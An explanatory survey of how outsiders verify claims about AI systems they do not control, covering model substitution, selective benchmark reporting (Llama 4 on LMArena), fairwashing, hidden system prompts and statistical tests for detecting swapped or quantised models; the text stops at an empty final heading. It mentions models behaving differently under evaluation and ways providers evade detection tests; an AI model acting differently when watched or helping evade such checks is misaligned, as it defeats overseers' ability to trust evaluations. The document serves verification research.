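# Verifying Claims About an AI System That Someone Else Controls

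## What does it mean to verify an AI system that someone else controls?

Verifying an AI system means using evidence to check claims about which model is running, how it behaves, or how its developer trained it. This is hardest when the party making the claims also runs the system, because that party decides what evidence others receive. Most AI users face this difficulty because they reach a model over the internet, on machines that belong to its developer or a cloud company, and see only its responses.

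An ordinary case illustrates most of the difficulty. An AI company gives an outside auditor early access to a new model. The auditor tests it for three weeks, finds that it refuses to help with cyberattacks, and publishes a report. The company then launches a product and tells customers that it runs on the model the auditor tested. A hospital that bought the product, a regulator, and the auditor whose name is on the report all want to know whether this is true. Such arrangements are becoming more common. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, though doubts remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

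The company is the controller, the party that runs the system and makes claims about it. The hospital, the regulator and the auditor are verifiers. The company can see the model, the hidden instructions it adds to each request, the filters around the model, the logs and the machines. The auditor saw a pre-release version's answers through an interface the company had set up, along with the documents the company chose to provide. The hospital sees the answers to its own questions, a model name and some public documentation. It cannot run the model for comparison because the company keeps the model secret. Large models are also too big for a client to rerun, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

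A model's name is weak evidence of which system is answering. OpenAI has attached to some of its responses a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, repeatedly sent the same request from one account for two months and collected 69,600 of these codes under six model names. The name with the fewest distinct codes, a dated snapshot that OpenAI documents as fixed, returned 37, and the name with the most returned 223. A customer therefore cannot use the code to tie today's answer to last month's audit. The variation does not show that OpenAI swapped any model, since new server software could also change the code, and OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code means.

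### Four kinds of claim

The company is making a claim of identity when it tells the hospital that the system running now is the one the auditor tested. The most obvious breach is substitution, where the company serves a different model for some or all requests. But the system includes more than the model. Kind (2025), in *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?*, writes a model's answer as O = M<sub>P</sub>(I), where I is the input, P the settings (such as how much randomness to allow), M the model and O the output. A provider can interfere with any of the four by adding text to the question, changing the settings, using another model, or editing the answer before returning it. It can also change the software around the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers a developer who advertises a safety filter and then skips or misconfigures it. The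 company could likewise serve the hospital the audited model with the audited filter switched off, and the product would then differ from the one the auditor tested even though the model was the same. Evidence of identity therefore has to connect a particular answer to a fixed list of components.

"The model refuses to help with cyberattacks" is a claim about behaviour, so even perfect proof of the model's identity would not settle it. An auditor can try only some of the requests that customers might send, which makes the evidence a sample and the conclusion statistical. The sample is most useful when it is fresh data, meaning test questions that are drawn after the company has locked the model and that the company did not know before then. A model may also act differently under test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared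 six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use, and all six had lower success rates in the evaluations. It is less worrying for evaluations to make models look worse than to make them look better, but a verifier with the right model and an accurate score would still have misjudged how it behaves in use.

Some claims are about training history, such as a company's claim that it never trained on the auditor's questions or that it removed certain data. A finished model is a very long list of numbers, and nobody can simply read its training history from them. The verifier needs records made during training and, to avoid relying on the company's word, a way to check that the training they describe would have produced this model.

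Claims that something did not happen are the hardest to verify. Suppose the company says it has no stronger model running internally without safeguards. The auditor can't check this by studying the audited model. They need a list of every place where the activity could have occurred, which for AI mostly means computer chips, and a record of what each one was doing. If the list leaves out even one warehouse of chips, the company could be running the stronger model there, however good the records from the other warehouses are.

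### Three ways evidence can fail

Evidence may be false, since the company could forge a log or alter the system's answers when it recognises the auditor's account. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator a report of what happened, from verification, which gives the regulator grounds for believing the report.

Evidence may also be true but selectively disclosed. If the company ran ten evaluations and hands over only the seven that went well, every page is genuine. The auditor needs to find out that the company ran ten, and checking the seven more carefully will not show that.

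The evidence may also describe a different system from the one that matters. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model. It scored 76% on the foundation's puzzles, and 88% with far more computing power. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The preview and release settings do not match exactly, and the high setting returned too few answers to score, so these results give only a rough measure of the gap. The cause is less doubtful, because OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, according to a notice the foundation added to its original post, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Also in April 2025, the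 leaderboard LMArena complained that Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 version it had ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Ristea and Mavroudis explain that this kind of failure is easy to overlook because "the system is safe" asserts both that somebody evaluated some configuration and found it safe, and that people who use the service now reach that configuration. An auditor can be right about the first while everyone who relies on the report is wrong about the second, even if nobody is dishonest. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, and the company rolled it back within four days. The model's name stayed the same, and researchers who had evaluated it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held. In *Frontier AI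 Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a broader version of this failure, which they call an abstraction error, in which one part of a company's activity is treated as though it stood for the whole. For example, an audit of the flagship product may be correct while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.

All three failures have happened in audits of online platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases in which companies shared faulty data that undermined published research or delivered promised data late or not at all. It also cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

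### Why companies refuse full access

Companies have real reasons not to let an auditor copy everything for inspection, even though that would make their claims easier to check. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without the company's filters, and gets for free what the company spent a great deal to make. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two leading developers. They also note that privacy law restricts who may see some datasets, and that export controls may restrict which foreign nationals may see certain information. An auditor who also works for a competitor could pass on what they learned, even unintentionally.

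*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) accepts that developers have justifiable worries about trade secrets, personal information and misuse, but observes that these worries can also become an incentive to evade scrutiny. A company with something to hide would give the same reasons for refusing scrutiny as one with legitimate worries, so outsiders can't tell the two apart by the refusal.

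Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its model to do well on them, and questions about weapons may be sensitive or even classified. At a May 2026 meeting on the subject, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, an organisation that builds tools for private data analysis, discussed arrangements that let the developer withhold the model and the auditor withhold the questions. The meeting's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), singles out the hospital's question, whether the model now running is the one that outsiders evaluated, as technically tractable and commercially useful. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific model.

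### The basic vocabulary

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training uses data to adjust the weights until the outputs are good. Inference runs the finished weights on an input to get an output. In the hospital's case, the company completed the training before the audit, and inference produces each reply to the hospital.

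A hash is a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two files that share a string. A hash is therefore a convenient way to identify a set of weights.

A commitment uses the same idea to fix something without revealing it. Suppose the auditor has reached a verdict, "pass" or "fail", and wants to prove next month that it did not change under pressure. Publishing the hash of the word alone would reveal the verdict, because the company could hash both words and see which one matches. So the auditor writes the word followed by a long random string, hashes the two together, and publishes the result. The company cannot work backwards from the hash to the word, a property called hiding. Next month the auditor reveals the word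 and the random string, and anyone can recompute the hash. The auditor cannot find another string that gives the same hash with the opposite word, a property called binding. The company can commit to its weights in the same way on the day of the audit. This fixes which model the auditor tested, but to establish which model the servers are using afterwards, the verifier also needs something that connects the commitment to the answers.

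One candidate is attestation, a signed report from hardware listing the software and data it has loaded. The report comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. The hospital may not be able to ask for one. *Beyond Training* found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for renting models, offers customers inference in this kind of environment through its interface.

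Another candidate is a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produced the answer. Cryptographers call the controller the prover and ask for two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a false statement convinces the verifier only with negligible probability, a guarantee that rests on standard cryptographic assumptions (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). A proof is also zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true, which keeps the weights secret. People in the blockchain industry often call any very short proof zero-knowledge, whether or not it hides anything.

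Where neither is available, the verifier can send questions and test the answers statistically. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest controller as dishonest, and its power is how often it detects a dishonest one. If the hospital runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate once a day, and the days are independent, an honest company has about a 97% chance of being flagged at least once within a year. A stricter threshold for flagging lowers both the false-alarm rate and the power. *CertClaim* (2026), a study of services that sell AI coding agents, found that existing tests either flagged honest providers who had made permitted changes to their set-up or missed models derived from the claimed one.

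In statistical terms, completeness amounts to a false-alarm rate of zero, and soundness to power very near 100%. But soundness covers every strategy a prover could feasibly carry out, including ones nobody has thought of yet, while a test's power refers to one particular way of cheating. A test that reliably catches the substitution of a much smaller model may therefore miss a subtle modification.

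### Where the field came from

By 2019 dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. A workshop in San Francisco that April led to a 2020 report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, which helped set the current agenda. It proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" is a much more plausible candidate than a promise to act in society's interests. The report sorted the possible tools into institutional ones, such as outside auditing and rewards for finding flaws; software ones, such as audit trails; and hardware ones, such as secure chips and precise measurement of computing power. For most claims it sought evidence rather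 than mathematical certainty, and it acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

Three years later, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how a government could check that a company or another government had not carried out a large training run that broke agreed rules. This is a much harder problem for the verifier. He assumed a prover who would cheat only if it could still appear compliant. In his design, chips save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, and must match every saved hash to a transcript that would have produced it. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for hidden logs and tampering, and governments track chip sales so that inspectors know how many chips there are to sample from. The developer can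 then support its claim that it did not carry out a prohibited run by accounting for what its chips did.

Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable, since inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip from each large run. For a world with ten million such chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, Shavit estimated that a 90% chance of catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At a thousand inspections per person, that would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate depends on mechanisms that did not exist, and he presented the design as a list of open problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. There was also no easy way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate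 modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would therefore cover only the chips that the prover allowed the verifier to monitor.

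## How can a controller mislead without stating anything false?

A controller can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to make. An AI company might publish only the evaluations that went well, or test 27 versions of a model and report only the best score. Economists have studied this behaviour since the 1970s, mostly in sellers and buyers, and their results help explain what a verifier can infer from a company's silence.

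### Talk, costly signals and evidence

"We take safety extremely seriously" is what economists call cheap talk, because a company gives up nothing by saying it and nobody can check it. A careless company gains as much from saying it as a careful one, so a customer learns almost nothing from it.

A costly signal is more informative if it is harder for dishonest senders to send than for honest ones. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes education in this model as an attempt by talented workers to signal their talents to employers. The signal works because studying is easier for talented workers, and it would work even if they learned nothing useful.

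An AI company could send a similar signal by promising to pay $100 million if its model causes a serious accident. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1% for a careful company and 20% for a careless one. The promise then costs the careful company $1 million on average and the careless one $20 million. If a reputation for care is worth $10 million, only the careful company will make the promise. A glossy safety report costs both companies about the same, so it is weak evidence of care. The promise is also weak evidence if the company can hide accidents or could not pay.

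The third possibility is verifiable disclosure, in which the company can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, as with a test certificate signed by an independent laboratory. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a company with bad results would gain nothing by withholding them.

### The unravelling argument

Suppose a laboratory has given every AI company a certificate with a safety score from 0 to 100, and all scores are equally common. Each company can show customers its certificate or keep it private, and customers pay more when they expect a higher score.

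If every company stays silent, customers expect the average score, 50. A company that scored 80 can do better by showing its certificate, and so can every other company above 50. Once those companies have disclosed, customers know that a silent company scored below 50, so they expect 25. Now the companies between 25 and 50 do better by disclosing, and customers' estimate of the silent ones drops to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every company has disclosed, except perhaps one that scored zero, for which disclosing makes no difference.

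In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. A verifier in this position would not need the power to compel disclosure, because it could make the same assumption about anything withheld.

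### Why AI companies can stay silent

The argument fails when customers don't know what evidence exists. Suppose that only half the companies took the laboratory's test, and customers can't tell which. A silent company might have a bad score or no score. Companies scoring below about 41 then stay silent, because customers expect a silent company to be worth about 41. That is the average across the untested companies, whose mean is 50, and the tested ones hiding low scores. Even if 90% of companies took the test, those scoring below about 24 could still hide their scores. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect when tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows that a product is poor says nothing, and buyers can't distinguish this from an inconclusive test.

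AI companies decide which internal evaluations to run, and outsiders rarely see a complete list. When a company publishes no result on a test of cyberattack skills, the result may have been bad, or the company may never have run the test.

Disclosure also has drawbacks for the company. Suppose every company has a score again, but showing the certificate hurts a company as much as losing ten points. Companies that scored below 20 now stay silent, because even a company that scored exactly 20 would be left with 10 after disclosing, which is the score customers already expect of a silent company. For an AI developer, the drawback might be a leaked trade secret or test question.

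Finally, customers have to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were too trusting when information was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so they had good reason to expect to benefit from withholding information. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes a similar pattern in voluntary nutrition labelling, where makers of healthier food disclose and others often do not. It argues that AI companies can likewise curate their benchmark results and model cards, the documents that summarise a model's abilities and risks.

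### Reporting the best of many tries

Because test scores depend partly on luck, a company can mislead by reporting only its best score, even if the models it leaves out are just as good. Suppose a model would answer 70% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and a test contains 500 of them. The standard error, which measures how much the score typically varies from one set of questions to another, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. Suppose the company tests several equally good variants of this model and reports only the highest score. If chance affects each variant's score independently, the expected results are as follows.

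| Variants tested | Expected gain, in standard errors | Expected reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.1% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 74.6% |

The usual error bar makes this worse because it describes a single test, not the best of several. A single variant has a 5% chance of scoring more than 1.64 standard errors above its true ability. With 27 variants, there is a 75% chance that at least one will.

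Real variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores are correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from picking the best variant is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because a company cannot select for luck that all its variants share. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in five variants of a small Qwen model. It was 0.46 when they treated the individual questions as the random sample, and 0.92 in one of the two tests when they resampled whole subjects. The best of 27 variants would gain about 1.5 standard errors at a correlation of 0.46 and under 0.6 at 0.92.

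An outsider doesn't know how many hidden variants there are or how correlated they are. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many variants a company could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. A single variant would get a lead of at least 3.01 standard errors by chance about 0.13% of the time. With 27 variants, the probability that at least one gets such a lead by chance is at most 27 times that, or 3.5%, however correlated they are, so the lead still passes the usual 5% standard. A lead of 2.61 standard errors passes for one variant, but for 27 it passes only if the variants are correlated enough.

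Applying the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on fixed test questions, showed that most leads were too small for hidden selection to matter. Of 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no selection.

### The chatbot ranking dispute

The best-known case of such selection involves Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. In April 2025 Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to the unreleased, customised version that LMArena complained about. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model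 falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta had disclosed the difference, but in fine print. In The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), a Meta spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". A Meta vice-president denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. The ranking had impressed Simon Willison, an independent researcher, who said he regretted not reading the small print.

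Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, adds that LeCun had said he'd had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama. So although this is an admission by a senior insider, he may not have seen the benchmarking himself.

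Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed that the problem was wider than one model. Companies could test private variants anonymously on Arena, see the scores and publish only the one they liked. In a sample of Arena contests collected between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 such variants from Meta, or 43 counting Arena's separate ranking for images, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, which gave them an interest in the outcome and a way to run experiments.

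In one experiment, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. In another, they entered two different candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. They also simulated larger numbers of variants, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

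LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed, and was not based on real Arena data. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It also noted that the two identical entries' scores were within each other's margins of error.

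A rough calculation supports LMArena on the size of the effect. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points by chance. With only 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would gain about 22. But pointing to the margins of error does not refute the criticism, because a model can climb several places through luck well within them, and 17 points were enough to pass four models.

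LMArena also argued that finding the variant people like best is a good use of a leaderboard. This is reasonable if the company releases a variant that is better than the others, since its advantage will last as new votes come in. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know about anything other than Arena voters' preferences, and a company that trains on the site's questions can fit its model to them.

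The two sides also disagreed about whether developers had fair access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew private testing was possible. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit variants, capacity permitting.

In its reply, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, scores would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), goes further by covering any model that its developer tested anonymously before release, however many variants the developer tried. The model's score is preliminary until it has received enough votes after release, but the policy does not say how many are enough. Arena also keeps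 a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had urged. It has not adopted their main proposals, to publish every private score permanently and to set a strict public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. New votes correct the released model's score, but readers still do not learn how many variants the developer rejected.

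### Explanations that fit the decision

A company can also choose among possible explanations. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan applicant because of her ethnicity, and the bank tells her that it rejects people who earn less than €40,000. She does earn less than that, so the explanation fits her case. She can't see the model, so she can't tell from one decision that income had nothing to do with it.

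Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and invents a reason. They prove that a user who receives a single explanation from a remote service cannot rule out such a lie, and they build a working example that hides discriminatory features from the user. The proof does not cover users who can compare many explanations. If the applicant meets someone who earned €30,000 and got the loan, the bank's stated rule must be wrong.

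To avoid such contradictions, a company can offer one simple rule that matches nearly all its decisions but looks fairer than the real system. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named this fairwashing in 2019. Suppose the bank receives 500 applications from men and 500 from women, and approves 300 of the men and 250 of the women. It then publishes a simplified rule that would make the same decisions, except that it would also approve 50 of the women the bank rejected. The rule seems accurate because it matches the bank's decisions for 95% of applicants, but it approves 60% of each group, which hides the real system's gap of ten percentage points.

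In *Washing the Unwashable* (2022), Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed detecting this by checking how well the simplified rule matches the real decisions within each group. In the bank's case, the rule matches all the decisions about men but only 90% of those about women, which would make an auditor suspicious. But the check needs a representative set of real decisions, and the applicant has only her own. If the bank chooses which decisions the auditor sees, it can leave out the ones that don't match the rule.

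### Remedies

One remedy is for the company to register each evaluation before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The entry would name the model, the test, the number of attempts and which result the company will report. If the plan is sensitive, the company can publish a cryptographic commitment to it, such as a hash, and reveal the details later. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks developers whether they tested earlier versions without reporting those tests and how they deal with the risk of selective reporting. It mentions hashes of private registrations as one possible safeguard.

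Registration restores the condition for unravelling, because verifiers know that a result should exist and can treat its absence as bad news. This works only if they can see every entry, since a company could otherwise register twenty secret plans and reveal only the one that worked. To prevent this, the register should number the entries and count any that the company never reveals as failures. A company could also run a test privately first and register it only once it knows that the model will pass.

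A complete log of test runs would expose rehearsals. A company's own log is weak evidence that every run was recorded, because anyone with a copy of the test can run it on a machine that keeps no log. The log is much stronger evidence when an outsider holds the questions and runs the test. Arena, for example, knows about every private variant tested on its site, so it could publish the full count without relying on the developers. The count would still need some interpretation, since testing 27 nearly identical variants gives a developer much less chance of a lucky high score than testing 27 very different ones. Yang and Chen's method also does not cover a company that uses each score to design its next variant.

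The verifier can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the test itself after the company has locked the model, and by using fresh data. In the earlier example, the company's best variant scored 74.1% on average, but it would average 70% again on 500 new questions because luck on the old questions does not carry over. The verifier does not need to know how many variants the company tried. The new score would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 500 questions, or about 1 point with 2,000. Selection can still bias the result if the company can keep requesting new tests until it passes, or can choose among several examiners and publish the most favorable report.

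An examiner may also be paid by the companies whose systems it examines. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 from a paid evaluation service whose customers include the laboratories it ranks. This gives Arena a reason to keep those laboratories happy, though it does not show that the payments affect the rankings.

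A fresh test also doesn't show what the company does with the model afterwards. Since the Llama 4 episode, Arena has required developers who give it a model shortly before launch to confirm in writing that they will release the same one, and it removes the model from the ranking if it finds a difference. The written confirmation gives Arena little assurance unless it can tell the two models apart.

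## Can outside queries show which model is answering?

Outside queries can often show that a provider is serving a different model from the one it advertises, if the verifier has a trustworthy copy of the advertised model. The verifier sends questions and uses the copy to calculate how probable the answers would be if the advertised model had written them. The provider doesn't have to cooperate or know about the test.

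### Evidence of substitution

Researchers in China, Russia and Iran can't buy access to OpenAI's models directly, and some researchers elsewhere find the prices too high. Many turn to unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found services from 17 such resellers in the code for 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

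The researchers then bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers, giving them 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider). They used a method called fingerprinting, in which they sent each endpoint questions that different models tend to answer differently, then looked for the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At two of the resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

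Chance errors can't explain eleven failures. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model, which would mean fewer than one false alarm in 24. But in four of the eleven failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, which is hard to explain as a way to save money. And the two "GPT-5" endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics exam. GLM-4-9B could hardly come so close, since Qwen2.5-7B, a similarly small model, scored 3% on the same exam. Either the fingerprinting misidentified what those endpoints were running, or they sent only some of their requests to a different model.

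The largest drop in quality came from the three resellers' endpoints for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which passed the fingerprint test. The model answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical exam correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have been serving the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

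Safety results also changed. With one method of disguising harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety researcher using a reseller would have thought the official model was safer than it is. The post *the name is not the model* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that sent the same 100 harmful requests to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro by two routes. Graders judged the result harmful for 57% of requests by one route and 12% by the other, although both routes returned the same version string.

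Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running but doesn't prove it, and that a mismatch doesn't establish that the operator meant to deceive anyone. A reseller, for example, may have bought its access from a supplier that made the swap.

### Comparing two samples of text

A verifier can treat the question of which model is answering as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider is serving the advertised model, and the verifier rejects it only if the answers would be very improbable in that case, usually with a probability of 5% or less. This cut-off sets the test's false-alarm rate.

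A single answer is rarely enough, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same model will answer the same question in many ways. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two collections of answers. The verifier takes about 25 prompts, collects ten answers to each from the provider, and generates ten more from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the verifier measures how similar they are by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The test then combines three averages:

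D = (similarity within the provider's answers) + (similarity within the trusted answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two groups)

If the same model wrote all the answers, a provider's answer is, on average, as similar to a trusted answer as two trusted answers are to each other. If the average similarity is 0.30 both within and between the two groups, D is 0.30 + 0.30 − (2 × 0.30) = 0. If only the similarity between the groups drops, to 0.25, D rises to 0.30 + 0.30 − (2 × 0.25) = 0.10.

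To find out whether 0.10 could be due to chance, the verifier can pool the answers, split them at random into two new groups, and calculate D again. Repeating this a thousand times shows what values of D to expect when the groups differ only by chance. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the verifier flags the provider.

The test's power depends on the kind of change. Its median power was 77.4% against providers who had compressed the model or added a hidden watermark to its text. The compression was quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run. When the researchers compared characters instead of the model's own units of text, as an outsider usually must, the test always detected a swap between unrelated models. It detected a swap between two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 75% of the time, and an 8-bit version of the smaller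 one only 7% of the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 endpoints at nine companies that rented out Llama models gave answers that matched those of Meta's originals. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. The answers from one Perplexity model differed from those of Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But they also looked less varied than the original's, which a change of settings could cause, so the test didn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that none of the companies heard about the work before publication.

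### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A provider could easily notice someone asking the same question ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asks each question only once and uses questions from real chatbot conversations.

For each question, the verifier generates 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model. It scores these answers and the provider's answer by how the trusted model ranks their tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step, the model ranks all possible next tokens by probability. An answer made entirely of its first choices gets the lowest possible score, and unlikely tokens raise the score. The verifier then calculates the fraction of trusted answers that score lower than the provider's. If 37 of the 100 do, the provider's answer has a rank of 0.37.

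If the provider is serving the advertised model, its answer is another draw from the same source, so every rank from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Over 100 questions, the ranks should be spread evenly. If the provider's model tends to produce tokens to which the advertised model assigns low probability, too many ranks will be close to 1.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the ranks are. With n ranks sorted from lowest to highest, it is

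ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r<sub>i</sub>]²

where r<sub>i</sub> is the i-th rank and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that rank would fall if the spacing were perfectly even. With only four questions, the even positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. The verifier rejects the null hypothesis if evenly distributed ranks would produce so large a value less than 5% of the time.

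Zhu and colleagues tried this on providers that swap only some of their answers, averaging the detection rate over every proportion from none to all. Their test detected a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 model in 39% of audits, compared with 21% for the test by Gao and colleagues. It detected hidden instructions that switch off a model's safety training in 86% to 90% of audits. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, its detection rate was about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

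Their trials also exposed a weakness in comparing characters. The older test flagged one company's Mistral endpoint every time, and the researchers traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

### Honest providers differ too

Both tests compare the provider's answers with those of a reference copy, and an honest provider's answers may not match for reasons other than a missing space. Providers choose the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. They may also use a setting that makes repetition less likely, or add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's question. They often don't document any of these choices.

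Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, examined 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that 44% departed from the model's official format for requests, in some cases by adding hidden prompts. To measure how much such additions matter, they ran five models with three different system prompts each and compared the answers with those the same models gave without a system prompt. The weights never changed, so any difference a test flagged was a false alarm. The test by Gao and colleagues raised 10 false alarms in 15 trials, and the rank-based test raised 8. Gao and colleagues' test flagged three of the five models even when the system prompt was a single space.

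The verifier can try to prevent this by treating a range of set-ups as honest and flagging a provider only if its answers fit none of them. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues had already used a small one, which accepted Meta's weights at either of two levels of precision. But accepting more set-ups makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose a test gives an average score of 2 to an honest provider with standard settings, 10 to an honest provider with a higher temperature, and 5 to a dishonest provider that swaps a tenth of its answers. A threshold of 3 catches the dishonest provider but also flags the honest one with the higher temperature. If the verifier raises the threshold to 11 to accept that honest provider, it misses the dishonest one.

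### Looking for individual odd answers

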